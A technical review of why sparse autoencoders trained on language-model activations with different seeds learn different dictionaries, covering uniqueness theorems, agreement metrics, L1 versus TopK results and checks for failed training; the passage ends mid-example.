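# When sparse dictionaries disagree: structural ambiguity and failed training in sparse autoencoders

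## Sparse dictionaries and the conditions under which they are unique

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break down the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. At each layer, the larger network computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token it reads. The individual coordinates of an activation rarely have a clear meaning, so the SAE rewrites the activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each of these vectors stands for one thing the model represents, such as a language, a topic, or an open bracket. They then label the vectors, trace computations through them, or add them to activations to steer the model.

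Training runs with the same data and architecture that differ only in the seed, the random number that fixes the initial weights, often produce sets of vectors that do not correspond. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) cites overlaps as low as 30% for one standard design. Yet theorems from signal processing prove that only one such set exists for data that meet certain conditions. Disagreement therefore means that training fell short, that the activations do not meet those conditions, or that the SAE solves a different problem from the one in the theorems.

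### Activations as sparse sums

SAEs rest on the linear sparse model. A feature is a variable that the activation is supposed to encode, such as how far a text is about tennis. The model gives each of m features a fixed direction aⱼ, and each input a number zⱼ for every feature. The activation x is then

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ = Az,

where the matrix A holds the directions as its columns and only a few of the numbers are nonzero.

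A layer with n coordinates has at most n linearly independent directions, but a language model plausibly tracks far more than n concepts. With m > n features, the equation Az = x generally has infinitely many solutions, so recovering the feature values z from x requires a further assumption. Sparsity, the assumption that only a few features are active in each input, can make recovery possible. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the example of a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon, which concerns tennis, two named players, a title match and England, but almost none of the other things a text might concern. If at most k values in z are nonzero (z is "k-sparse"), compressed sensing applies, the branch of signal processing that reconstructs sparse signals from few measurements. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning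 uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give its requirement as n ≥ Ck·log(m/k) for a constant C. For fixed k, the number of features that fit therefore grows exponentially with n.

Compressed sensing assumes that A is known, but nobody knows A for a language model, so an SAE has to learn directions and values together. Its encoder computes a code h = σ(Wx + b), where σ sets most entries to zero. Its decoder computes the reconstruction x̂ = Bh + b′. The matrix B is the dictionary, its columns are the atoms, and each entry of h, called a latent, is the coefficient of one atom. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to bring x̂ close to x. For example, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms and 40 active latents per token on 768-coordinate activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model.

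Two devices keep the code sparse. In an L1 SAE, σ replaces negative entries by zero and the loss carries a penalty on the sum of the latents:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + …).

λ sets how much extra reconstruction error the loss accepts in exchange for one unit less latent activity. Because the L1 penalty depends on the size of the latents, the atoms need a fixed length. Otherwise, the SAE could shrink the penalty by lengthening the atoms and scaling down the codes. A TopK SAE instead limits the number of active latents. Its σ keeps the k largest entries and zeroes the rest, and its basic loss is the reconstruction error alone.

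### The spark condition

Suppose first that someone does know A. The activation x determines its k-sparse feature values exactly when A meets the spark condition:

if Az = Az′ and both z and z′ are k-sparse, then z = z′.

Two k-sparse vectors differ in at most 2k places, so the condition is equivalent to requiring that every set of 2k or fewer columns of A be linearly independent. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) states this as a requirement that the spark of A, the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns, be greater than 2k.

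Take four coordinates, five features and k = 2, so that the spark must exceed 4. Let the first four directions be the coordinate axes e₁ to e₄. If the fifth is (1, 1, 1, 1), any four of the five directions are independent, the spark is 5, and the condition holds. If the fifth is a₅ = (1, 1, −1, 0) instead, then

e₁ + e₂ = (1, 1, 0, 0) = e₃ + a₅.

The spark is now 4, so the condition fails. One activation has two codes, each with two positive entries, and we cannot tell from the activation whether features 1 and 2 are present or features 3 and 5.

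Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that almost every matrix meets the spark condition once n is at least 2k. But verifying the condition for a particular matrix is NP-hard, so practitioners use substitutes such as mutual coherence, the largest absolute cosine between two atoms, or restricted isometry. Restricted isometry is a quantitative relative of the spark condition, and Nelson and colleagues adapt it to SAEs.

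Learned dictionaries can also fail the spark condition because their latents usually cannot be negative. A feature whose value takes both signs then needs two atoms pointing in opposite directions. If the two are exactly opposite, they are linearly dependent, so the dictionary's spark is 2 and the condition fails for every k.

### A uniqueness theorem

When A is unknown, one can always reorder the atoms, or double an atom's length and halve its latent, so A can be unique only up to reordering and rescaling its atoms. Hillar and Sommer prove the following.

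*Fix m and k < m, and let C(m, k) be the number of ways to choose k features out of m. There exist N = k·C(m, k)² k-sparse vectors z₁, …, z_N such that, for every matrix A with m columns that meets the spark condition, the data Az₁, …, Az_N have only one k-sparse factorisation. If a matrix B with m columns and k-sparse codes h₁, …, h_N satisfy Bhᵢ = Azᵢ for every i, then A = BPD and hᵢ = PDzᵢ, for some permutation matrix P and invertible diagonal matrix D.*

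P does the reordering and D does the rescaling. Only the true matrix A, not the rival B, has to meet the spark condition. The version that Song and colleagues adapt for SAEs is weaker in this respect because it requires both dictionaries to meet the condition.

For k = 1 the proof is short. Each activation is a multiple of one column of A and also of one column of B, so those columns are parallel. No column of B can be parallel to two columns of A, because those two would then be parallel to each other, which the spark condition rules out.

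For larger k, the argument uses the support of a code, which is the set of its nonzero entries. The data contain k·C(m, k) activations for each support, and any k of them span that support's subspace. The rival dictionary has only C(m, k) supports, so at least k of these activations must share one of them. The rival's subspace for that shared support must then equal the true subspace. Once every true subspace is matched in this way, intersecting them gives the individual directions, because subspaces that share exactly one feature intersect in that feature's line.

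Real reconstructions are never exact, so Garfinkle and Hillar extend the uniqueness result to allow for noise. If another sparse dictionary of the same size reproduces every activation to within a small enough ε, each of its atoms, after reordering and rescaling, lies within C₁ε of the corresponding true direction. The constant C₁ depends on A and on the data. It has an explicit formula, but no efficient way to compute it in general is known, so practitioners cannot easily calculate how much disagreement a given reconstruction error permits.

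They also relax the requirements on the data. The data need only include a collection of supports in which every feature occurs equally often and the supports containing a given feature share only that feature, with sufficiently many varied activations from each support. A may even violate the spark condition, provided that no two supports in the collection combine into a linearly dependent set of columns. In their example, k = 2 and the six directions are e₁ to e₅ and e₁ + e₃ + e₅. Directions 1, 3, 5 and 6 are dependent, so the spark condition fails. But if the data contain only neighbouring pairs (1 with 2, 2 with 3, and so on round to 6 with 1), no two pairs combine into that set, and the dictionary is still recoverable.

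The guarantee weakens when a rival dictionary has more atoms than there are features. If each feature appears in r of the supports in the collection, every extra atom removes r − 1 true directions from the guaranteed set. In the example of neighbouring pairs, r is 2, so each extra atom removes one direction. With 4,096 features and r = 40, a little over a hundred extra atoms leave no direction guaranteed. This matters because nobody knows how many features a language model has, so nobody can size an SAE to match.

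The data requirements also grow quickly. For 16 features with 3 active, there are C(16, 3) = 560 possible supports, and the deterministic theorem requires 940,800 activations. Hillar and Sommer's version with random values needs only four activations per support, or 2,240 in all. Song and colleagues tested a setting of this size, with 8 coordinates and 50,000 activations. TopK SAEs with exactly 16 atoms recovered the true directions at a mean absolute cosine of 0.97, while standard SAEs reached 0.63. The theorem's data requirement cannot be met at the scale of the Pythia dictionaries, because there are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 atoms out of 4,096 and training used 512 million tokens. Recovery may still be possible, because these counts are sufficient but not necessary. In simulations on small cases, Garfinkle and Hillar found that a small fraction of the prescribed data was usually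 enough.

### What the theorem assumes

Besides the spark condition there are five assumptions, and activations can plausibly violate every one.

1. Each feature is one-dimensional, with a single direction and a single value; a feature that fills a plane breaks this, because many pairs of axes describe the plane equally well.
2. Supports vary freely enough to separate the features; nested concepts break this, because a text about border collies is always a text about dogs.
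3. Features combine by addition; interactions break this, because the joint contribution of two features is then more than the sum of their separate ones.
4. The data are plentiful and varied; rare concepts break this, because they turn up in too few combinations to pin their directions down.
5. Every activation is a sum of at most k atoms, exactly or within a small error; a feature that runs along a curve breaks this, because a few fixed directions can only approximate the curve piece by piece.

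The first two lie closer together than the list suggests. Suppose two one-dimensional features always appear together, with positive values z₁ and z₂ that vary independently. Define b₁ = 2a₁ − a₂ and b₂ = 2a₂ − a₁. Then

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = ⅓(2z₁ + z₂)b₁ + ⅓(z₁ + 2z₂)b₂.

The new pair uses two positive latents, as the old pair did, and reconstructs every activation perfectly. Two inseparable features and one two-dimensional feature therefore look the same from the activations alone. When Peng and colleagues extend uniqueness to rival dictionaries of other sizes, they accordingly exclude features that coincide exactly.

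### Data, objective and optimiser

A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the objective fix it, up to reordering and rescaling, given unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Nelson and colleagues instead call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent trainings on unlimited data give nearly the same atoms and codes, whether or not these match anything real, so their definition also depends on the optimiser. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) requires perfect reconstruction to imply recovery of the true features, which is more than agreement between runs. Much confusion about seeds goes away if one asks separately whether the data fix the dictionary, whether the objective fixes it, and whether the optimiser finds it.

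Hillar and Sommer's theorem concerns all k-sparse factorisations of the data. It does not cover gradient descent, and they leave convergence open. Structural ambiguity occurs when different dictionaries reach the same best loss because of how the activations are distributed, so better training cannot remove it. The pair b₁ and b₂ above is a small example.

The training objective can favor a wrong dictionary even when the data are sufficient to identify the correct one. Suppose two perpendicular features of strength 1 appear sometimes alone and sometimes together, and an L1 SAE has three atoms of length 1. When both features are present, reconstructing the input with the true atoms requires latents that sum to 2. An atom pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with a single latent of about 1.41. This merged atom lowers the loss, so training may produce it with every seed,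 and the runs would then agree on a dictionary with an atom that corresponds to no feature.

An objective can also allow too many solutions. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that SAEs can reach near-zero reconstruction error without recovering any true feature, even on synthetic data that obey the linear sparse model. This is consistent with the uniqueness theorem. The analysis treats features as appearing one at a time and considers only reconstruction error, so a code may use several latents for a single feature. If the code could use only one latent, the k = 1 argument would guarantee that the dictionary recovered the true directions. The non-uniqueness here comes from the objective, so it is not structural ambiguity.

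Song and colleagues argue that TopK training meets the theorem's conditions: exact sparsity, low error, and an encoder that recovers any k-sparse code from its decoded output. The last condition is the least secure, because zero error on the training data guarantees it only for codes the encoder produces on that data. The encoder is also a limitation because the theorem allows any codes, while an SAE must compute them with one matrix and a cut-off. On noiseless synthetic data from 4,096 random directions, Nelson and colleagues found a mean cosine of only 0.606 between matched atoms of different TopK runs. With signed latents, a regulariser and a five-step encoder, the mean cosine rose to 0.999 on the same kind of data.

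Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, also attribute seed variability to the objective, but for a different reason. The SAE loss covers only one layer, and they argue that identifiability requires a dictionary whose span stays closed as the activation passes to the next layer. This property may be worth having, but the classical theorem establishes a unique dictionary from one layer's activations without it, so its absence cannot by itself explain why two runs disagree.

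The remaining cause is optimisation failure, where runs differ because at least one has not reached the best loss that its architecture and data allow. Tang and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) each appear alone, and the SAE has two latents but can use only one at a time. Suppose the first latent fires for both features with the atom (½, ½), and the second never fires. The SAE then reconstructs both features as (½, ½), with a squared error of ½ each and a total loss of 1. A dictionary with one atom per feature would reach 0, but the gradient is zero because one atom cannot do better on two perpendicular features and the second latent receives no gradient while it is inactive.

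Tang and colleagues prove that such stopping points exist for a large class of patterns in which one latent activates for several features. The theorem covers points where changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not reduce the loss. Gradient descent changes both together, so it may escape some of these points. But it evidently still gets stuck in places, because when Tang and colleagues restarted inactive latents while training an SAE on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, it reached a lower final loss than a standard run without restarts.

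## Measuring how much two dictionaries disagree

When two SAEs differ only in random seed, published estimates of the share of latents on which they agree range from under 2% to over 90%. Part of that spread comes from the SAEs and part from the measure used, so researchers need to measure disagreement carefully before looking for its cause.

### Matching the atoms

The order of the atoms in a dictionary is arbitrary, so comparing two dictionaries starts with pairing their atoms. We scale every atom to length 1, so that the inner product of two atoms is the cosine of the angle between them. For dictionaries with atoms b₁, …, b_m and b′₁, …, b′_m, we then compute the cosine cᵢⱼ between bᵢ and b′ⱼ for every i and j.

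Nearest-neighbour matching gives each atom in one run the atom with the largest cosine in the other, so several atoms may share a partner. One-to-one matching looks for the permutation π that maximises the total

c₁π(1) + c₂π(2) + … + c_mπ(m).

The Hungarian algorithm finds this permutation exactly, but its running time grows with m³, so Song and colleagues reported only overall scores for their dictionaries of 65,536 atoms.

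One-to-one (Hungarian) matching and nearest-neighbour matching nearly agree on real SAEs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the Hungarian partner of most latents was also their nearest neighbour. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, a study of 96 seeds on GPT-2, obtained almost the same set of matched latents with both methods. The methods differ when one run merges features that the other separates. Suppose one run has perpendicular atoms a₁ and a₂, and the other has a single atom halfway between them. That atom has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so nearest-neighbour matching at the usual threshold of 0.7 counts both as found, while one-to-one matching counts only one.

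A cosine threshold of 0.7 is loose, since it allows an angle of about 46 degrees. In the inseparable pair from the previous section, with a₁ and a₂ perpendicular and of length 1, the other dictionary's atom b₁ = 2a₁ − a₂ has a cosine of 0.89 with a₁, and b₂ has the same cosine with a₂, so two different dictionaries count as the same at this threshold. But 0.7 is far above chance in a language model. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 coordinates, the nearest to a given atom typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.15. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve differential equations, reports the shares above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 together, so readers can see how much the result depends on the threshold.

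Some researchers take the absolute value of the cosine, which counts an atom and its opposite as a match. This suits the uniqueness theorem, which allows atoms to be scaled by negative numbers. But it can overstate agreement between SAEs whose latents cannot be negative, because opposite atoms then move the reconstruction in opposite directions.

The runs also need independent initial weights, because a shared starting point inflates the match rate. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this explains earlier success in matching latents between layers. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tracks the share of atoms with a neighbour above 0.9 during training. The share rose to 0.198 after 200 million activations for runs with different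 seeds, but fell to 0.300 for two runs with the same initial weights and different data orders. A match rate therefore depends on the training budget as well as the activations.

### Scores built from the matches

The simplest score is the share of matched latents:

share = (number of i with cᵢπ(i) ≥ 0.7) / m.

Paulo and Belrose use a stricter version. Each latent also has an encoder direction, the row of W that determines when it fires. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the atoms and once on the encoder directions, and call a latent shared if both runs give it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. They call the rest orphans. Any fraction based on a threshold like this ignores the degree of mismatch, because a pair at 0.69 and a pair at 0.05 both count as failures.

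Song and colleagues average the cosines instead. Their pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC, is

PW-MCC = (1/m) · max over π of (|c₁π(1)| + |c₂π(2)| + … + |c_mπ(m)|).

The average does not show how similarity varies across pairs, so a dictionary with half its pairs at 1.0 and half at 0.6 scores the same as one with every pair at 0.8. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses the nearest-neighbour version, which never gives a lower score than this one for the same two dictionaries if both versions use absolute cosines.

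In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) computed three scores on the same SAEs, which they trained on images of handwritten digits with three seeds. Some runs were "tied", meaning that the decoder started as a copy of the encoder and the atoms had a fixed length. Some runs had an L2 penalty on the weights in the loss.

| Training | Mean nearest cosine | Nearest cosine above 0.7 | Strictly shared |
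|---|---|---|---|
| Untied, no penalty | 0.24 | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Tied, no penalty | 0.48 | 48.3% | 1.7% |
| Untied, L2 penalty | 0.51 | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| Tied, L2 penalty | 0.39 | 42.9% | 12.5% |

The scores rank the SAEs differently. The untied SAE with an L2 penalty has the highest mean cosine, but the tied SAE without a penalty has more than six times as many latents above 0.7. Nearly all of the tied SAE's matches fail the strict test.

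The percentage of shared latents also depends on how many latents are live. When Jedryszek and Crook added the L2 penalty to TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the strictly shared fraction of live latents rose from under 2% to about 35%. But at k = 40 the penalty also left only 1,699 of the 16,384 latents live, so the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller relative change than the change in the percentage.

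With more than two runs, one can score each latent separately. Choose one run as the anchor and train N others. The reappearance probability of latent i is estimated as

p̂ᵢ = (number of the N runs with an atom whose cosine with bᵢ is at least 0.7) / N.

Gerasimov and colleagues introduced this estimate with N = 95, where its standard error is at most 0.05. With two other runs, the error can reach 0.35. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) labels a latent stable if it has a match in both of two other runs and unstable if it has a match in neither. A latent that reappears in half of runs would get each label a quarter of the time. Even with many seeds, the score covers only concepts that the anchor learned, and it counts a concept as absent from a run that splits it between two atoms.

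### Comparing codes and subspaces

Similar atoms can still fire on different inputs. Let T be the set of tokens on which a latent fires, and T′ the set for its partner. Their overlap is the intersection over union,

J = |T ∩ T′| / |T ∪ T′|.

If one latent fires on 100 tokens and its partner fires on those and 100 others, J is ½. One can also compute the overlap for each token by replacing one run's active latents with their matched partners and comparing these with the other run's active latents. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compares expected and actual active sets within one SAE. It adds recall and precision to distinguish expected latents that did not fire from unexpected latents that did.

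*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) prefers this overlap to cosine similarity when one design restricts each atom to a few nonzero coordinates, because such an atom cannot have a high cosine similarity with a dense one even if both represent the same feature. Rare latents tend to get low overlaps, so the paper also gives a necessary control, which is to compare each score with that of random token sets of the same size.

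J does not measure how strongly the latents fire. For the inseparable pair, both dictionaries use two positive latents on exactly the same tokens, so J is 1 although the values differ. A correlation between the latent values would show the difference. Comparing atoms or codes does not show what a latent does to the larger network, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also removing the contribution of each latent in a matched pair separately and comparing the effects on the network's output. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share of matched pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

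Individual atoms may also disagree while groups of them span the same subspace. Let V hold r perpendicular unit vectors that span the main directions of a group of atoms in one run, as found by a singular value decomposition, and let x₁, …, x_q be the corresponding group in the other. The overlap is the average squared length of the second group's atoms after projection onto the first group's subspace:

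overlap = (1/q)(‖Vᵀx₁‖² + … + ‖Vᵀx_q‖²).

For example, two runs may describe the same four-dimensional subspace with four perpendicular atoms each, rotated so that every atom in one run has a cosine of ½ or −½ with every atom in the other. No atom then has a match at 0.7, but the overlap is 1. For random atoms in n coordinates the expected overlap is r/n, so a high overlap is weak evidence that the runs agree when r is close to n. A whole SAE dictionary usually spans the entire activation space, so the comparison is informative only for a smaller group of atoms, such as the orphans.

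### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth feedforward block of Pythia-160M. Both training runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. By the strict definition, 42% of the latents were shared. The cosine similarities of matched latents had two peaks, one for close counterparts and one for nearly unrelated pairs. Pairs on which the encoder and decoder matchings agreed had an average cosine of 0.72, and the others averaged 0.33.

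Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs and compared all 36 pairs among the nine. About 35% of latents in a given run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring, independently in each run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. The disagreement is therefore concentrated in a large group of latents that almost never recur. The share of latents unique to one run fell slowly as the number of seeds grew. A power law that levels off above zero fitted this decline better than one that falls to zero, although nine seeds are few for such an extrapolation.

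Many orphans are interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent, then scored how well the explanation predicted which texts activate the latent. Latents shared by more seeds scored higher on average, but many orphans also scored well. One orphan, which scored 0.865, fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. One-to-one matching can't show whether the second run lacks the concept or expresses it through several latents.

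The share also depends on the settings. It fell as Paulo and Belrose increased the number of latents or the number active at once (k), and rose with longer training. It was fairly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last layer. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, it was 30%. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at comparable sparsity.

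Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations, not a universal list of the model's features. They attribute the disagreement to local optima in the loss, but their measurements do not test that explanation, because several dictionaries tied for the lowest loss could produce the same match rates. *PhysSAE* instead takes a mean matched cosine of about 0.35 to mean that the seeds found equally valid dictionaries, but poor training would also give a low cosine.

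### The case for consistency

Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-160M (the running sum that each layer reads from and adds to), using 500 million tokens and three seeds. For each design, they tried several sparsity settings and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. TopK reached 0.818, and the standard L1 design reached 0.474. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and two seeds, TopK reached 0.790 and the L1 design reached 0.572.

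Their averages conceal how strongly agreement depends on how often a latent fires. In the TopK SAEs on Pythia, latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average matched cosine of 0.51, while the 33 most frequent averaged 0.96. PW-MCC weights every latent equally, so it reflects rare latents more than the ones that account for most activations on a typical token. Paulo and Belrose found a less regular pattern. The rarest latents were mostly orphans and the most frequent recurred in every run, but between those extremes frequency tended to fall as similarity rose.

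Feature pairs with high cosines do tend to have similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of the features' explanations on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, the version published at the ACL conference, that researchers should treat consistency as an essential criterion for SAEs and report it as a standard measure alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Other groups cannot replicate a finding about a latent that appears in only one run, and if latents do not carry over between dictionaries, researchers have to label each new one from scratch. When an SAE is trained on private data, outsiders cannot inspect the data, so recurrence across runs is one of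 the few signs that a latent is more than an accident of training. Steering and unlearning also assume that the target latent is well defined.

Song and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that SAEs offer only a pragmatic decomposition, and they reply that such a decomposition is more useful if its parts are stable. Another is that circuits matter more than individual features, and they reply that a circuit is hard to verify if its latents change between runs. They accept that single runs are good enough for exploration, but not for claims about causes or safety.

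These reasons support measuring consistency more strongly than they support maximising it. In the synthetic test described earlier, PW-MCC ended close to the recovery scores, 0.97 for TopK SAEs and 0.63 for standard ones. By a rough calculation, random dictionaries with 16 atoms in 8 dimensions would score about 0.6, so the standard SAEs had recovered very little. When Song and colleagues gave TopK SAEs 160 atoms for 80 features, recovery was 0.95 but agreement between runs was only 0.77. The SAEs had learned several good approximations to the same feature, and the matching did not pick out the same ones in each run. Disagreement can therefore overstate how much the runs have missed.

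Agreement can also overstate recovery, because an error that all runs share, such as the merged atom that an L1 penalty favours, raises PW-MCC. Song and colleagues describe PW-MCC as a practical lower bound on recovery, and the bound held in their simulations. But choosing settings by PW-MCC alone may favour shared errors.

### Why 30% and 0.80 can both be right

A share of 30% and a mean cosine of 0.80 measure different things, although they sound incompatible. If s is the share of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.7, the mean cosine of all the pairs must lie between 0.7s and 0.7 + 0.3s. If the share is 30%, the mean can be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.79, while a mean of 0.80 requires only that at least a third of the pairs reach 0.7. Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder matching to agree, which can lower the share further.

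The SAEs probably differ as well. In the TopK SAEs that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia, 13,640 of 16,383 matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58. Given the mean of 0.818, more than half of all pairs must have exceeded 0.7. Their dictionaries had half as many atoms as Paulo and Belrose's Pythia dictionaries and an eighth as many as their Llama ones, and smaller dictionaries agree more. Song and colleagues also used a different site in the network and chose k for agreement. Training length, however, favors agreement in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, which were trained on sixteen times as many tokens on Pythia.

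### L1 against TopK

The choice of measure does not so easily explain the conflict over which design is more stable. Song and colleagues found TopK much more stable on both of their language models, but the results of three studies of GPT-2 favour L1. One is the comparison by Paulo and Belrose. In another, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that L1 SAEs learned similar atoms from different seeds. SAEs trained only to preserve the model's output did not, but agreement returned when the SAEs were also trained to reproduce the activations of later layers.

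Gerasimov and colleagues found that 0.3% of latents in an L1 SAE reappeared in almost no other run, against 9.8% for a TopK SAE with about the same number of active latents. The L1 SAE also explained less of the variance in the activations, 83% against 89%, but this does not seem to account for the whole gap. When an L1 SAE and a TopK SAE both explained about 86%, the shares were still 0.6% and 5.3%.

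Dead latents, which never or rarely fire, may account for part of the conflict. Song and colleagues' standard SAEs had many more dead latents than their TopK SAEs, and the near-zero cosines of dead latents lower the average over the whole dictionary. Song and colleagues may also have tested too narrow a range of settings. On Pythia, their best standard SAE used the strongest penalty they tried and their best TopK SAE used the smallest k, so either design might do better outside that range. The studies also used different language models.

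A fair test would train the L1 and TopK designs on the same activations, match them on active latents and explained variance, and score the live latents with both a share and a mean. If L1 still did better, one possible reason is that its penalty distinguishes between codes that TopK's objective scores equally.

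## Checking whether training failed

Disagreement between two runs is evidence that the activations are ambiguous only if both runs have reached the best loss they can. They may fall short because the loss has many points where training can get stuck, because some latents died, or because training ended too soon. Runs that reach the best loss may still disagree if the encoder, width or k prevents them from learning the true dictionary. One can check for each of these problems before looking for structure in the activations.

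### Unequal losses

The easiest check is to compare the runs' final losses on held-out activations. Runs with the same architecture and data have the same best possible loss, so if one run's loss is higher than another's by more than the sampling error, that run has not reached the best loss. Equal losses are less informative, because two runs can get stuck at different solutions with the same loss.

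The SAE loss is non-convex, partly for a harmless reason. Reordering the atoms leaves the loss unchanged, but averaging two orderings usually gives a bad dictionary, so the loss would be non-convex even if the dictionary were unique apart from its order. Matching atoms between dictionaries removes differences in order. Training can also stop at the harmful points described earlier, where one latent serves several features. Tang and colleagues show that, once we fix which features make each latent fire, the loss is convex in the encoder or the decoder when the other is held fixed, but not in both together. Their theorem gives a stopping point for every grouping that puts at least two features together, provided that an encoder can produce the grouping. Ten features can be grouped in 115,975 ways, only one of which gives every feature its own latent, so two seeds can easily settle into different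 groupings.

When runs A and B have equal losses, one can try transplanting atoms from B into A. One copy of A receives the atoms that B has and A lacks, with their encoder directions, in place of latents that rarely fire. A second copy, the control, receives no transplant. Both copies then train for the same number of additional steps. If the transplanted copy ends with a lower loss than both the control and B, neither original run had reached the best loss.

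Experiments on synthetic data show that training can miss the true features by a wide margin even when the activations are not the cause. Tang and colleagues generated activations from 1,000 known features in 768 coordinates and trained SAEs with 16,000 latents. The average cosine between each feature and its nearest encoder direction was 0.983 for the TopK SAE. For the L1 SAE it was 0.205, not far above the roughly 0.15 expected from random directions. They then added a penalty that held some latents at known feature directions. With this penalty, the share of the other features that the TopK SAE recovered at a cosine above 0.95 rose only from 84.9% to 87.6%.

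### Dead latents and short training

An atom whose latent never fires stays close to its random starting point, so dead latents in two runs match only by chance. One can check for this by counting the latents that never fire over a large sample and recomputing the agreement without them. If most of the disagreement disappears, dead latents were the main cause. One can also restart the dead latents and see whether the loss falls.

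Restarting dead latents does not always solve the problem. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt trained an SAE on GPT-2 and moved dead latents to new random directions every 15,000 steps, but 11% of the latents were still dead at the end. Nelson and colleagues instead add an auxiliary loss that keeps latents alive, start the encoder as an approximate inverse of the decoder, and scale the activations to length 1. They found that error and stability depended heavily on such details, so the reliability of a comparison between seeds depends on how the SAEs were trained.

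Plotting loss and agreement at saved checkpoints against the number of training tokens helps detect undertraining. If agreement is still rising at the end, the runs needed longer. The loss alone can mislead because rare latents contribute little to it. A latent that fires 2.4 times per million tokens, like the rarest ones in the Pythia SAEs of Song and colleagues, gets about 1,200 updates in a run of 500 million tokens. Agreement can therefore level off for common latents while rare ones are still changing. Agreement can also stop improving altogether, and the next section describes a case in which the share of unstable latents levels off at 10 billion tokens.

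More data helps only if the method is short of data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) compared SAEs with classical dictionary learning, which alternates between solving for the codes and updating the atoms. The test activations had 47 coordinates and were generated from 100 features, with 10 active at a time. With 1,000 samples, the correlation between the classical method's codes and the true feature values rose from about 0.5 to about 0.98. The SAEs did worse than the classical method at every sample size.

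### The wrong width or k

If k is smaller than the number of features active in a typical input, the SAE has to leave some out or give common combinations an atom of their own. If k is too large, the SAE can use several latents for one feature, and the many ways of doing so give the same TopK loss. Width causes similar problems. An SAE with too few atoms has to drop or merge features, and which ones can vary between runs. If there are more atoms than features, nothing fixes the directions of the spare atoms.

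*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* proves, for a simple setting, that an SAE of the right width recovers the true features at its best solution. It assumes that the SAE uses one matrix for both encoder and decoder, that no two feature directions have a positive cosine, and that features are so rare that they almost never appear together. If the SAE has exactly as many latents as features, the best solution is unique up to reordering and recovers the features. If it has more, the true features padded with zeros are still among the best solutions, but the theorem does not rule out others. Extra width need not prevent recovery, though, since the TopK SAE in the test by Tang and colleagues had sixteen latents per feature.

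The check is to retrain the dictionary with several seeds over a grid of widths and values of k. If agreement between runs peaks clearly near a point where the error stops falling quickly, this suggests that the original setting was wrong. If agreement only rises as the dictionary shrinks, the result is harder to interpret, because a small dictionary may keep only the common features that runs agree on anyway.

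### An encoder too simple for its dictionary

An SAE computes its code with one matrix and a cut-off, whereas a solver searches for the best code for each activation separately. The difference in quality between their codes is called the amortisation gap, because the encoder spreads the computation of the search over the training set. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough.

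An example adapted from *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* shows the gap in two dimensions. Take three atoms of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees:

a₁ = (0, 1), a₂ = (0.87, −0.5), a₃ = (−0.87, −0.5).

If the feature values are (0.4, 0.2, 0), the activation is x = (0.17, 0.3). An encoder that takes the inner product of x with each atom and sets negative results to zero returns (0.3, 0, 0). It misses the second feature and leaves a quarter of the squared length of x unexplained, although the dictionary is perfect.

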